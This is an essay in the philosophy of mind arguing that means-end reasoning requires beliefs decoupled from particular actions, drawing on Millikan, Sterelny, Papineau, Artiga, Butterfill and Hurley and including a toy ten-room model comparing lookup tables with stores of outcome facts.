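# Why practical reasoning needs beliefs that are not tied to particular actions

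## Beliefs, desires and the two ways a state can fit the world

A dead ant gives off oleic acid as it decays. When a living ant in the nest detects the acid, it carries the corpse outside. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on the philosophy of animal minds, describes this response as inevitable.

A person who learns that there is a dead body in the next room might ring the police, feel for a pulse in case the news is wrong, or lock the door to keep the children out. If she is the murderer, she might look for a carpet to hide the body in. She might also do nothing that evening and mention it in court two years later. The news alone does not determine which of these she does.

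The person and the ant both register a corpse. A common answer in the philosophy of mind to how they differ is that the person has separate states for two jobs, while the ant, as described, has a single state that does both. One of the person's states records that there is a body in the room. Others concern what she wants, such as to be safe or to see somebody punished, and she decides what to do by relating the record to these wants. Sharper senses would not explain the difference, since the ant may be the better detector. Having more responses available would not explain it either, since we can imagine an ant with forty rigid responses to forty smells. Real ants may be less rigid than this, but the contrast needs only an ant that fits the description.

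### What beliefs and desires are

A representation is anything that portrays the world as being a certain way, such as a sentence, a map or a memory. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau explains representation through truth conditions. A representation divides the ways things might be into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false if he did not, and that condition is the thought's content.

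Desires have contents as well, although "true" is the wrong word for them. Somebody who wants Elvis to visit Paris has a desire that his visit would satisfy. Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, accordingly speaks of the "satisfaction condition" of a representation, a phrase that covers both cases. A farmer may want it to rain tomorrow while her neighbour merely believes that it will. The same weather would satisfy the want and make the belief true, so the difference between wanting and believing must lie somewhere other than in the weather they are about. (Millikan denies that one can peel a content away from the attitude that holds it, but the point about the farmer does not depend on that.)

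The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Frost's *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012) quotes the passage in full. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake lies in what he did, and changing the word on the list to "margarine" would not correct it. If the detective has written "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should change the word.

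Millikan retells the story with a single list, which makes the point clearer. Somebody can use the same list to shop from or to take an inventory, and the use determines whether the list or the contents of the bag need correcting when they disagree. Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit*, a phrase that Frost credits John Searle with bringing into the philosophy of mind. A belief is like the inventory, because it has to fit the world and is mistaken if it does not, while a desire is like the shopping list, because the world has to change to fit it. If the person in the example believes that there is a body in the study and there is none, she should drop the belief. If she wants a study with no body in it and there is one, she has made no mistake, and the study has to change to fit her desire.

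"The door is shut" is in the indicative mood and "Shut the door" is in the imperative. Philosophers also use these words for inner states, according to their roles. An *indicative state* has the job of matching how the world is, and an *imperative state* has the job of bringing the world to match it. Millikan calls these two kinds of state "descriptive" and "directive". A sentence's role can differ from its grammatical mood. For example, an officer who tells a recruit "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" is giving an order, though the sentence has the grammar of a prediction. The roles don't depend on grammar, so an ant, which has no grammar, can have states with either role or both. Millikan calls a single state with both roles, as opposed to two states joined together, a pushmi-pullyu state, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books.

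Millikan explains "job" in terms of biological function. The function of a type of thing is, very roughly, what things of that type have done that explains why more of them keep appearing. A thing may seldom perform its function. The eyeblink reflex, for example, fires uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. On her definition, a state is directive when it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce the situation it represents. Desires can meet this definition even if most are never fulfilled, and even if a few, like the desire to square the circle, cannot be.

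Her definition of a descriptive state does not mirror this one, because it depends on what must be so for the users of the state to do *their* jobs by relying on it in the normal way. Her example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help its owner keep dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and both uses require that there be an umbrella in the closet. Saying that an indicative state has the job of matching the world is therefore shorthand for this definition.

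### The dispute over direction of fit

The metaphor of fit is easier to illustrate than to define. Michael Smith tried to replace it with a difference in dispositions in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and again in a 1994 book. On his account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not *p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp give counterexamples to both halves in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win but loses that desire when they begin to lose. One could repair the account for the driver's case by requiring that she believe what she seems to see, but the definition of belief would then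 be circular.

Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, prefers a normative reading. On the crudest such reading, false beliefs ought to change to fit the world, and the world ought to change to fit desires. Frost finds it hard to see in what sense the world ought to change to fit someone's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. He thinks the whole idea of direction of fit is hopeless because the two supposed directions are not a single relation and its reverse. He also denies that Anscombe held it, because her shopper's mistake is in his performance, which is an event and not a state of mind.

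These are serious objections to direction of fit as a *definition*, but they weaken the contrast between the ant and the person much less. That contrast requires only that beliefs and desires play different roles, and Sobel and Copp themselves find it plausible that their broad roles differ, for instance in inference.

### Why neither kind is enough by itself

A person needs desires to motivate her actions and beliefs to direct them. Without any desires, she could know that there is a body in the next room, that the telephone is in the hall, and that the police come when someone rings them, but none of this would incline her to pick up the telephone rather than the newspaper. If she had no beliefs, and her only desire was that the police should know, she would have no idea how to bring that about, so one movement would seem as good as another.

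Millikan concludes that if purely descriptive states are useless until they combine with goals, and purely directive states are useless until they combine with facts, then an animal with either kind must already be able to combine the two. Combining them is called *practical reasoning*, or means-end reasoning. It means choosing an action by using beliefs about its effects to relate it to something wanted. These beliefs are conditional, and *Decoupled Representation* gives their form as "If I perform behaviour B, then I can achieve goal G".

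Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2010) with an everyday example, his own thoughts on waking one morning. He needs a haircut and won't have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to talk philosophy, so he had better go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded, but the day is fine and the walk takes only twenty minutes, so he should put on these shoes now. None of his beliefs about barbers, trains or the weather is tied to putting on shoes. On another morning, the belief that the tube is crowded might have led him to stay at home.

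David Hume is associated with the claim that belief needs the help of desire to motivate action. *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, explains how philosophers have tried to base this claim on direction of fit. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves, among other things, having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that this state is desire. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, rejects the last step. She agrees with Smith that no state could both tend to vanish and tend to endure when its owner perceives that not *p*. But she argues that a belief might tend to vanish on evidence against *p* while disposing its owner to bring about something else. For example, someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she met a decisive reason against it, but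 until then the belief disposes her to be faithful. Bromwich concludes that all beliefs can motivate without an independent desire, because believing something partly consists in being disposed to act as if it were so.

Even if she is right, ringing the police and fetching the carpet both count as acting as if there were a body in the next room. Something besides the belief has to determine which one a person does, and that is enough for the contrast with the ant.

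### Decoupled beliefs and the thesis

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, calls representations like the person's *decoupled*. Decoupling is a central theme of the first part of his *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), a book on the evolution of cognition, especially human cognition. A *coupled state* registers something and has the function of producing one kind of response to it. A *decoupled belief* tracks the world and can guide many kinds of action without having the function of producing any particular one. A coupled state need not be crude. An ant that checked for stillness as well as acid before acting would make fewer mistakes about corpses, but its state would be just as coupled.

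The thesis is that only a creature whose beliefs are separate from its desires and not tied to particular actions can reason about which means would achieve its ends. Millikan supplies the account of descriptive and directive states, and of the more primitive states that are both. Sterelny supplies the idea of decoupling and an explanation of how it evolved. Papineau shares Millikan's approach to representation and admires Sterelny's book. He is also the thesis's most useful critic, because he asks exactly what an animal would have to do for each notion to apply to it.

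Philosophers dispute almost every term in the thesis. Sterelny measures decoupling by the range of behaviours a representation can prompt. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, prefers to ask whether the same representation leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. The choice affects how many animals count as having decoupled representations. Sterelny conjectures that these may have arrived only with the great apes, while Papineau expects to find them much more widely. Sterelny also separates drives such as thirst from preferences, which represent a change the animal aims at in its surroundings, but Papineau doubts that the distinction is so sharp. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, raises a difficulty for the claim that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states. He argues that adding this claim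 to the core of theories like Millikan's implies that all representations are pushmi-pullyu states, which would leave no purely indicative states for anyone to reason with.

Whether practical reasoning needs decoupled beliefs also depends on what counts as reasoning. In *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* (2001), Papineau held that other animals use only those means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach the same end, while humans can learn a new means by watching. In *Human Minds*, he tries several precise versions of the idea that only humans do means-end reasoning and concludes that all of them fail, because some well-attested animal behaviour meets each definition. He also allows that a fish with an inborn disposition to feed when hungry carries the information that this behaviour yields food, and that its hunger and perceptions combine with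 that information in a "rudimentary practical inference". If that counts as practical reasoning, then practical reasoning may not need decoupled beliefs at all, and anyone who thinks it does has to explain what the person with the body in the next room is doing that the fish is not.

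## States that describe and command at once

Papineau's fish feeds only when hunger and perception combine. Millikan thinks that many signals between animals, and many states inside them, are simpler because a single signal or state plays both roles. One of her favourite examples is a hen's call to her chicks when she finds food. Her claim about the call rests on a theory of what functions are and how they give a state its content.

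### Where functions come from

A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) concludes from such cases that a thing's function depends on its history, not on what it can do now, and calls a function of this kind a *proper function*.

Millikan's definition of proper function has two branches. Under the first, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did some job, and it exists partly because they did it. Pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, and those animals passed on the genes that build hearts, so pumping is the function of a heart. Under the second, if a device has a function and normally performs it by producing something, the product has that function too, even if it isn't a copy of anything. Her example is a chameleon,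 whose skin contains a mechanism that rearranges pigment to match the background. Even if no chameleon has had exactly this pattern of colours before, the pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, because the mechanism does.

The second branch matters most for minds, since people constantly have thoughts that nobody has had before. On Millikan's account, the desire to climb Mount Everest backwards gets its function from the mechanisms that form desires and act on them. Natural selection favoured those mechanisms, though it never favoured that particular desire.

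Looking to history also allows for representations to be wrong, which any theory of representation has to explain. A false belief is still a belief about the world, just as a can opener that fails to open cans is still a can opener.

The theory has an odd consequence. If scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of a living person, the double's heart and eyes would have no function, and neither would its scratching when it itched. Millikan accepts this because she is trying to find what underlies the cases in which people speak of functions, much as chemists found that water is H2O. She does not mind if the result conflicts with what people would say about imaginary cases. The consequence hardly affects the comparison between ants and people, since both have the history the theory requires.

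### From functions to contents

On this theory, a representation stands between a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that uses it. The two mechanisms may belong to different animals, as when a beaver detects danger and splashes the water with its tail, and other beavers hear the splash and flee. They may also belong to the same animal. Artiga describes a salamander that forages less when it smells a predator such as a garter snake. One mechanism registers the odour, another reduces the foraging, and the representation is the state between them.

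The history of these mechanisms determines the state's content. A state directs whatever it has the function of getting its user to bring about, and it describes whatever had to be true for earlier users to succeed. Fleeing at the sound of a splash helped beavers when there was danger nearby and wasted their time and energy when there was not, so the splash means that there is danger.

A full explanation of the beavers' past success would also include gravity, but the splash is not about gravity, so the theory uses only the least detailed explanation that accounts for the success. Millikan calls the conditions in which earlier users succeeded "normal", but she does not mean average. She points out that if someone tossed every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and we could learn nothing from them about what a mouse's behaviour is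 for.

### The hen's food call

When the hen calls, her chicks run to her and eat. Millikan assumes that this is the only effect on chicks for which natural selection has favoured the call. The call's function is then to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive, and its content is roughly "come here now and eat". But the call can succeed in the normal way only if there is food where the hen is, so it is also descriptive, with the content "here's food now".

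The description and the command in a hen's food call have different contents, because different things satisfy them. If there is food and the chicks ignore the call, the description is true but the chicks have not carried out the command. If the hen calls when there is no food, the description is false whatever the chicks do.

In Millikan's view, the hen's call connects directly with the chick's action, so that the place where the hen finds food determines where the chick goes. She assumes that the chick goes there without forming the belief that there is food over there, retrieving its desire to eat, or working out that going there would satisfy the desire. She thinks that other animal signals, such as the honeybee's dance, probably also connect directly with action.

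Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither is an experimental result. An obvious test of the second, checking whether a chick that has just eaten stays where it is, would not settle much. Artiga, drawing on a later book of Millikan's, considers a rat that presses a lever when a light goes on, but only if it is hungry. The rat's behaviour depends on its hunger as well as on the light, but Artiga still counts its representation of the light as pushmi-pullyu, because the link from light to lever is nearly automatic. Papineau's test for decoupling varies what the animal wants, so anyone who prefers that test has to explain why a rat that presses only when hungry does not pass it.

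### Why the call is not a belief joined to a desire

Millikan thinks that pushmi-pullyu states, which describe and direct at once, are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives. She therefore denies that a hen's food call is two messages joined together, one about food and one about where to go. An animal with a pure description can store information it has no immediate use for, and an animal with a pure directive can represent a goal it does not yet know how to reach. Both need some way of bringing facts and goals together later, but a chick that simply runs to the call does not.

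A reply to Artiga in *Biology & Philosophy* (2020) offers a way to tell a pushmi-pullyu state from two joined states. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the shops are shut can set aside the part about the shops and infer from the rest that the washing is getting wet. If a chick's state were a conjunction, the chick could likewise use the part about food as a premise for something else, such as the conclusion that the hen will stay where she is for a while. If the chick can do this, its state is not pushmi-pullyu. The person who learns of the body in the next room can use the news as evidence in court two years later, so her state is not pushmi-pullyu.

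Millikan also expects that the combined states evolved first. Organisms often become more complex when a structure with several purposes gives way to structures with one purpose each, and she thinks beliefs and desires arose from pushmi-pullyu states in this way. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, Millikan (2002) holds that even the most primitive representations are mostly about things at a distance rather than at the surface of the senses. For example, the hen's call is about food, although only sound reaches the chick.

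### Intentions and social norms

Millikan thinks that people have kept some pushmi-pullyu states rather than replacing them all with beliefs and desires, because for certain purposes a combined state works at least as well as two separate ones. Her main example is intention.

Suppose a woman intends to be at the barber's at ten. The intention has the function of getting her there, so it is directive. But she also uses it as a fact about her future, for instance when a friend suggests coffee at ten and she says she can't. Many philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. Millikan suggests that this is a biological fact, rather than the truth about the concept of intention it would appear to be if beliefs and desires were the only basic states. The woman's brain already represents what she is going to do, and a second copy for planning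 would waste space, so the brain uses the same representation both to get her there and to plan around her being there.

The hen's call describes food and directs the chicks' movement, whereas the woman's intention describes and directs the same thing, her being at the barber's at ten. The two also differ in what they respond to. A change in where the food is changes what the chicks do, while a change in the woman's goals changes the future she represents. If she decides on eleven instead, she both goes at eleven and expects to be there at eleven.

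The argument from wasted space is suggestive but not strong, since evolution does not always avoid duplication. Millikan also cites Marc Jeannerod, who reported in 1994 that imagining a movement and performing it involve partly the same area of the brain. He suggested that we imagine an action without performing it by inhibiting the usual connections to the motor pathways. This fits her proposal, but one area can contain more than one kind of state, so it doesn't show that picturing and intending are the same state.

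Her other proposal concerns social norms. An adult who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is describing what people do and telling the child to do the same. Millikan suggests that people often grasp norms in the same undivided way, as "what one does" or "what teachers do", which would help them coordinate. For example, driving on the right is useful to each driver only if the others do it too, and a thought that both produces the behaviour and leads people to expect it from others would keep the practice stable. The same mechanism would also pass on customs that coordinate nothing, which may be why people object to eating peas with fingers.

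Millikan calls these ideas speculations. She acknowledges that people also have more sophisticated ways of thinking about norms, which separate description from prescription. For example, a visitor can know that the locals queue for the bus without feeling any urge to join them.

The thesis that practical reasoning needs decoupled beliefs requires people to have some beliefs that are not tied to particular actions, but it allows them to have other states that are. Intentions fit the thesis especially well because practical reasoning often produces them. The woman forms the intention to go to the barber only after relating her beliefs about barbers to her wish for a haircut.

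### Artiga's objection

Artiga's argument that Millikan's theory makes *all* representations pushmi-pullyu, a little simplified, runs as follows:

1. A state is a representation only if it stands between a producer and a user that have the right functions.
2. Whenever a state stands in this position, some condition explains how its user has succeeded in the past, and there is also something that the state has the function of getting its user to do.
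3. The state describes the condition that explains its user's success.
4. The state commands whatever it has the function of getting its user to do.

It follows that every representation both describes and commands. The premises are meant as an account of what representation is, so this would hold for any possible representation, not only those that have evolved. The belief that Elvis visited Paris would be an instruction of some kind.

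The conclusion would also remove one of the main reasons for believing in pushmi-pullyu states. They are attractive partly because they could explain where pure commands and pure descriptions came from. On this account, states with both contents existed first, and the contents later separated. If no state can have one content without the other, that separation never happened. Artiga points out a simpler alternative, on which the hen's call has only descriptive content.

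The obvious response is to restrict the fourth premise to coupled states. The hen's call is a command because it has one particular effect on the chicks, whereas a belief about an umbrella can lead to almost any action. Papineau writes that a state loses its imperative content when it is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour, and Millikan says something similar about representations not dedicated to purposes settled in advance.

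Artiga answers by imagining beavers that respond differently to a splash. Some hide, some run away, some go to attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop to think. All these responses have helped beavers in the past. The splash still means danger, because danger made each response useful. But he argues that to reach this verdict, we had to settle which responses were relevant, since otherwise nothing would make danger the content rather than some other condition. So the splash has the function of producing a definite set of responses, and the fourth premise applies to the whole set.

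He considers one more reply, that only *basic* representations are pushmi-pullyu. It is hard to find a feature that separates basic representations from others and also explains why their contents should differ. Simplicity can't be that feature, because Millikan counts some sophisticated human thoughts and sentences as pushmi-pullyu too.

### The replies, and what is left of the objection

Millikan replied in *Erkenntnis* (2023), which had published Artiga's paper. She says that he misunderstood her position and left out central features of her theory that are incompatible with his argument.

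Millikan's 1995 definitions suggest that the fourth premise is the weak point. For Artiga, a state commands any effect that it has the function of producing in its user. On Millikan's definition, the state must also represent that effect, as a blueprint does. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet may help keep its owner dry, but it doesn't represent her as dry or indicate that she is to be kept dry. The hen's call is different because its location determines where the chicks should go. This alone does not refute Artiga, because Millikan says that what a state represents depends on its function. She therefore needs an independent account of which functions give a state directive content. A natural requirement is that differences in the state correspond to differences in what its user is to do, as they do with the call.

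Treating a whole set of responses as a command raises a further problem. The umbrella belief might lead the person who holds it to fetch the umbrella, to leave it where it is, or to conclude that Susan has returned it. An instruction to do whichever of these suits her would give her no guidance, because her desires would still have to settle which one she did. Artiga himself allows that the imperative content of coupled states may be much more determinate than that of decoupled ones. That concession is nearly enough to support the thesis. The umbrella belief still counts as decoupled, even if we grant that it also has a very unspecific imperative content.

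The 2020 reply in *Biology & Philosophy* instead defends pushmi-pullyu states on the ground that they explain how organisms adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without inference. Many simple organisms do this, whatever the right theory of content turns out to be. On this view, if Millikan's theory cannot accommodate such states, the theory is inadequate, and the states are not in doubt. But the reply defends much less than Millikan does. It gives pushmi-pullyu states little or no role in the signals of complex animals or in human thought and language, and it suggests that they are at best borderline representations, because they work without inference. If this is right, Millikan's account of intentions is wrong, but the contrast between the ant and the person is, if anything, sharper.

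Artiga's objection has more force against purely imperative states. Drinking when thirsty has benefited animals because their bodies were short of water, so by the third premise thirst describes a shortage of water as well as directing the animal to drink. That seems plausible for thirst. It is less plausible for the desire that Elvis visit Paris, and a defender of Millikan could say that this desire does not vary with any condition in the world that its user relies on. The thesis can still be true if some desires also describe, as long as some beliefs do not command.

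He is also right that the theory does not explain the mechanism that separated the two contents. Millikan's remark that general-purpose structures often give way to specialised ones makes it likely that something like this happened, but it does not explain what an animal would gain from a description that was no longer also a command.

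## The argument from practical reasoning

An animal whose descriptions are no longer also commands can use one description for several purposes. The argument that only such an animal can reason about means and ends runs as follows:

1. Practical reasoning selects an action because the action would bring about something the creature wants.
2. To select an action for that reason, the creature needs a belief of the form "If I do B, G will follow", along with a desire for G.
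3. It must be able to use the belief when it does not want G, and to go on wanting G when it cannot do B.
4. A coupled state allows neither, because the creature cannot use the record or keep the aim without the response.
5. A creature with only coupled states therefore cannot reason practically.

This version combines claims from three writers. Millikan says that facts and goals, once separate, are useless until something brings them together. Sterelny describes true beliefs as a "fuel for success" that helps an animal in many different actions. Richard Chappell quotes that remark in his 2005 post *Decoupled Representation*, adds the conditional belief in premise 2, and concludes that practical reasoning is impossible without decoupled representation.

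Millikan claims, also in her essay *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, that separation requires practical reasoning. Chappell claims the converse, that practical reasoning requires separation. A creature that reasoned without this separation would be a counterexample to his claim but not to hers. Her argument therefore does not establish the thesis, which has to rest on premises 3 and 4.

Premise 3 is easiest to see in the case of the woman who has learned of the body. Suppose she believes that the police will come if she rings them. If she wants them to come, this belief gives her a reason to ring. If she is the murderer, the same belief gives her a reason not to ring and to keep her guests away from the telephone. A mere tendency to ring whenever she wanted the police would not guide her in that situation. Her desire has to be just as independent of any one action. If she stopped wanting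 the police to come when she found the line dead, she would never think of running to the neighbours.

It seems possible for a creature with a single permanent goal, G, to reason about how to reach it, even though the creature would never use a belief about G without wanting G. It might know that one path leads to water and another does not, and choose accordingly. The premise therefore has to be about what the creature could do if its wants changed, whether or not they ever do.

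According to this argument, practical reasoning requires beliefs and desires, but it may also require other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers of action now widely think intentions are a further kind of state, which cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires and has its own role in planning. The argument is compatible with this view because its premises don't specify what happens between relating B to G and doing B.

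### A world with ten rooms

We can count what the separation saves in a small invented world. It has ten rooms, each with a panel of eight buttons. Each button produces one result, such as coffee, heat or music, and the same button can do different things in different rooms. In each episode, a creature starts in one room, wants one thing and presses one button, which ends the episode. Over its life, it may want any of G different things.

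One way to build the creature is to give it a table of responses, with entries such as "in the kitchen, wanting coffee, press button 3". The table needs an entry for every combination of room and goal, which makes 10G entries.

Another way is to give the creature a store of outcomes, with entries like "in the kitchen, button 3 gives coffee". It needs 10 × 8 = 80 of these, plus a list of its G goals with the result that would satisfy each, for a total of 80 + G. When the creature wants coffee in the kitchen, it goes through the kitchen's eight entries until it finds one that ends in coffee.

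| Number of goals (G) | Table of responses (10G) | Store of outcomes plus goals (80 + G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 81 |
| 8 | 80 | 88 |
| 9 | 90 | 89 |
| 30 | 300 | 110 |

With S situations, A actions and G goals, the table needs SG entries and the store needs SA + G. The store is therefore smaller when G is greater than AS/(S − 1), which here is 80/9, or just under 9. When there are many situations, this threshold is close to A, so the store saves space roughly when the creature has more goals than actions. A creature with one goal is much better off with the table, which is also quicker to use because it takes one look instead of up to eight.

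Suppose somebody rewires the kitchen so that button 3 gives heat instead of coffee. The creature with the store replaces one entry, and all its later choices take account of the change. It stops pressing button 3 for coffee and can start pressing it for heat. If button 6 also gives coffee, the creature already has that on record. The creature with the table has to correct every entry that relied on the old fact. If it used to press button 3 both for the taste of coffee and to stay awake, it has two entries to correct, and correcting one leaves the other wrong. It may also have to try the other seven buttons to find another source of coffee. Its entries for other goals imply what some of those buttons do, but it can consult only the entry for its current goal.

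Suppose instead that the creature develops a taste for music. The store needs one new entry, on the list of goals, while the table needs ten, one for each room. With eight buttons to try in each room, the creature may have to make 80 presses to fill in the table. The creature with the store made its 80 presses earlier, when it filled the store. They help it now only because it recorded which buttons played music before it had any interest in music. If it had recorded only the results it wanted, it would have to press the buttons again.

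### Usefulness and necessity

As long as the wiring and the goals stay the same, a correct table and a correct store can lead to the same button every time, so an observer could not tell which the creature had. A larger table would also work after rewiring. If each of the 80 facts could be either of two ways, there would be 2^80 possible arrangements, about 1.2 × 10^24, and a table with 10G entries for each arrangement would give the right button in all of them. No animal could have such a table, but it is logically possible. Economy and flexibility are therefore good reasons to expect evolution to separate facts from goals, but they do not prove that a creature must separate them to behave as if it reasoned.

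The giant table does need a record of the current arrangement, and this record looks rather like a belief because it matters whatever the creature wants. But the record could be a single serial number, with no part that stands for the coffee button.

The argument involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about what counts as reasoning: a creature that looks up "wanting coffee, press button 3" is not reasoning from the fact that button 3 gives coffee, however well it does. The five steps support only this claim, which could be true even if lookup tables required no resources. The second claim is that a creature with many goals in a changing world does better with a store of facts. The arithmetic supports only this second claim, which could be true even if people decided to call looking things up "reasoning".

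Whether the creature with the table reasons depends partly on what it takes to act for a reason. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) discusses a man, Ashwin, who buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. She may adore lilies, or she may hate them but appreciate being given flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, so something must determine which one is Ashwin's reason. Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists think that this depends on Ashwin's state of mind, for instance on whether he acts on the belief that Sarah likes lilies. Teleologists, among whom he counts Millikan, think that it depends on the function of the action. On their view, if such purchases succeeded in the past because the recipients liked lilies, and that success explains why Ashwin now buys them, then Sarah's liking lilies is his reason.

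By this Teleologist standard, the creature with the table has a reason for pressing button 3, since it has that entry only because button 3 gave it coffee before. By the Mentalist standard, it has such a reason only if one of its states represents that button 3 gives coffee. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 therefore relies on the Mentalist sense of "because", and a Teleologist could accept premise 1 without accepting premise 2.

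Butterfill thinks each side is right about a different kind of action. Someone who runs for the last bus has a clear purpose, but she may not know whether she is running to reach the bus in time or to make the driver notice her and wait. Butterfill calls such actions information-based but unreflective. He contrasts them with actions people perform partly because they are aware of their reasons as reasons. The thesis requires much less than this awareness. A creature that goes through eight entries looking for coffee relates a means to an end, even if it cannot care whether its choice is reasonable. Butterfill thinks that infants, dogs and rats act purposively without reflecting on reasons, and the thesis allows that some of them have decoupled beliefs.

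Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, dismisses worries about look-up tables as "overwrought" and "biologically irrelevant". In her view, rationality depends on what the whole animal can do, and the machinery inside it need not have the same structure as the reasoning it makes possible. She is surely right that no animal runs on a table with 10^24 parts. Small tables are a more serious possibility, since they need fewer resources than a store of beliefs when a creature has few goals. But a creature with a small table behaves differently from one with a store as soon as a fact changes or it acquires a new goal, so Hurley too could deny that the two have the same rational capacities.

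Her position conflicts with the argument only over the giant table, which produces the same behaviour by a different mechanism. The creature with the giant table does not reason if reasoning is a particular way of arriving at an action, but it does if reasoning is a capacity to act appropriately across a wide enough range of cases. Experiments on animals are unlikely to settle which view is right, but they can show whether a given animal has that capacity.

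### Causal knowledge locked in dispositions

The creature with the small table differs from an ant in more than its number of responses. Recognizing that it is in the kitchen leads it to press button 3 when it wants coffee and another button when it wants heat, so its representation of the kitchen is decoupled by Papineau's preferred test. But its knowledge that button 3 gives coffee exists only as a tendency to press button 3 when it is in the kitchen and wants coffee.

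Papineau suspects that most animals are like this. They register particular facts about their current surroundings in perception. For example, a temporary change in the visual system might record that there is a fruit tree ahead, and that record can serve different motives. But he thinks that animals normally hold their knowledge of what causes what in their dispositions to act. When a rat learns to get food by pressing a lever, its inclination to press when hungry holds the information that pressing yields food. Sterelny denies that this information is decoupled, on the grounds that experiments have shown the rat doing only one thing with it. Papineau offers a deeper explanation, which is that if the information consists in an inclination to press, it can guide only pressing.

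Papineau illustrates the limitation with an imaginary primate. When it is hungry, it shakes apple trees to bring down the fruit. When a predator threatens it, it throws any apples within reach. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. The primate has the information that shaking trees produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators, but it will not shake the tree, because only hunger makes it do so and it is not hungry. A creature with the two beliefs "If I shake the tree, I will have apples" and "If I throw apples, the predator will leave" could infer that shaking the tree would help it drive the predator away.

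Papineau is unwilling to rest much on the distinction between procedural knowledge, or knowing how, and representing a causal fact, although some readers will say that the primate has only the former. He argues that a disposition must have some physical basis in the animal, and that this basis can play the part a sentence would play in reasoning. He credited the fish with a rudimentary practical inference for the same reason.

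Even if we grant him the word "inference", the woman in the house differs from the fish because she can use her belief that the police come when someone rings as a reason not to ring. The fish has the information that feeding behaviour yields food, but it can use this only to feed, not to avoid food. Premise 2 should therefore require an *explicit* causal belief, one the creature can use in choices other than the one in which it acquired the belief. A creature whose causal knowledge is tied to specific actions lacks the beliefs the argument requires, even if its particular beliefs are decoupled.

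Locked knowledge limits animals less than it may seem, because they can also associate one stimulus with another. A dog that approaches food when hungry, and has learned that a bell precedes food, will approach when it hears the bell, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching at the sound of a bell alone. In effect, the dog has combined "approaching food leads to eating" with "bells are followed by food". Cases like this led Papineau to give up his earlier view that other animals never use untried means. Animals also come to value things that regularly precede a reward, such as a landmark on the way to a feeding place, which lets them chain several pieces of locked knowledge together.

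New behaviour is therefore poor evidence of explicit causal beliefs. Papineau thinks the important change in evolution was from holding causal information in dispositions to representing it explicitly, so that an animal can use it in open-ended inference. He leaves open whether this has happened in a number of animals or only in the recent human lineage.

### How general the beliefs must be

"Open-ended" could be read very broadly. Human beliefs about causes apply to things as remote as volcanoes and interest rates, but it would be a strong claim that practical reasoning requires beliefs with that range.

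Hurley argues that acting for reasons requires much less. In her view, it requires the possibility of making mistakes and a kind of flexibility she calls *holism*, which is the ability to combine one end with different means, and one perception with different intentions. An animal with this ability can try something, fail, and try another way of getting the same thing. She thinks acting for reasons does not also require a second kind of flexibility, *inferential promiscuity*, which is the ability to take thoughts apart, recombine their elements freely, and apply them far from one's present surroundings and needs.

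Animals can then have what Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons for acting are bound to a certain context, such as dealings with other members of the group. An animal might work out whom to avoid from seeing who outranks whom, but be unable to make the same kind of inference about anything else. Acting for a reason still requires some flexibility. A dog that salivates where food usually arrives will go on salivating even if this stops the food from coming, so Hurley denies that it salivates in order to get food.

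Her distinction fits the argument well, because Premise 3 requires a belief to be free of any particular goal, and such a belief can still apply to only one context. The creature with the store knows only about ten rooms and can infer nothing about buttons in general, but it can use each of its 80 facts for or against pressing a button. If an island were so small that an animal had only one goal and only ever faced one situation, beliefs about outcomes would give the animal no advantage over a single fixed response.

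In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan (2014) sets a more demanding standard for a kind of thought that she believes only humans have. She describes a dog, Rover, who has to learn to tell cats from rabbits. A cat may turn and scratch him, while a rabbit may dive into the brush, so if he confuses them, his actions will go wrong and he can learn from that. But nobody can test an idea of Napoleon or a distant star by handling them. People test such ideas by checking whether independent ways of judging agree. If alcohol, mercury and gas thermometers all give the same melting point for a substance, that is evidence that they are measuring something real and that the person using them has recognised the same substance each time.

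A thinker can discover a mistake through disagreement only if it can represent two judgements as incompatible, which Millikan argues requires negation. Honeybee dances lack negation. Bees have no dance for the absence of nectar in a place, and two different dances do not conflict, since there may be nectar in both places. In the older essay on purposive behaviour, Millikan concludes that animals without negation in their inner representations could learn new concepts only if those concepts were directly tied to action.

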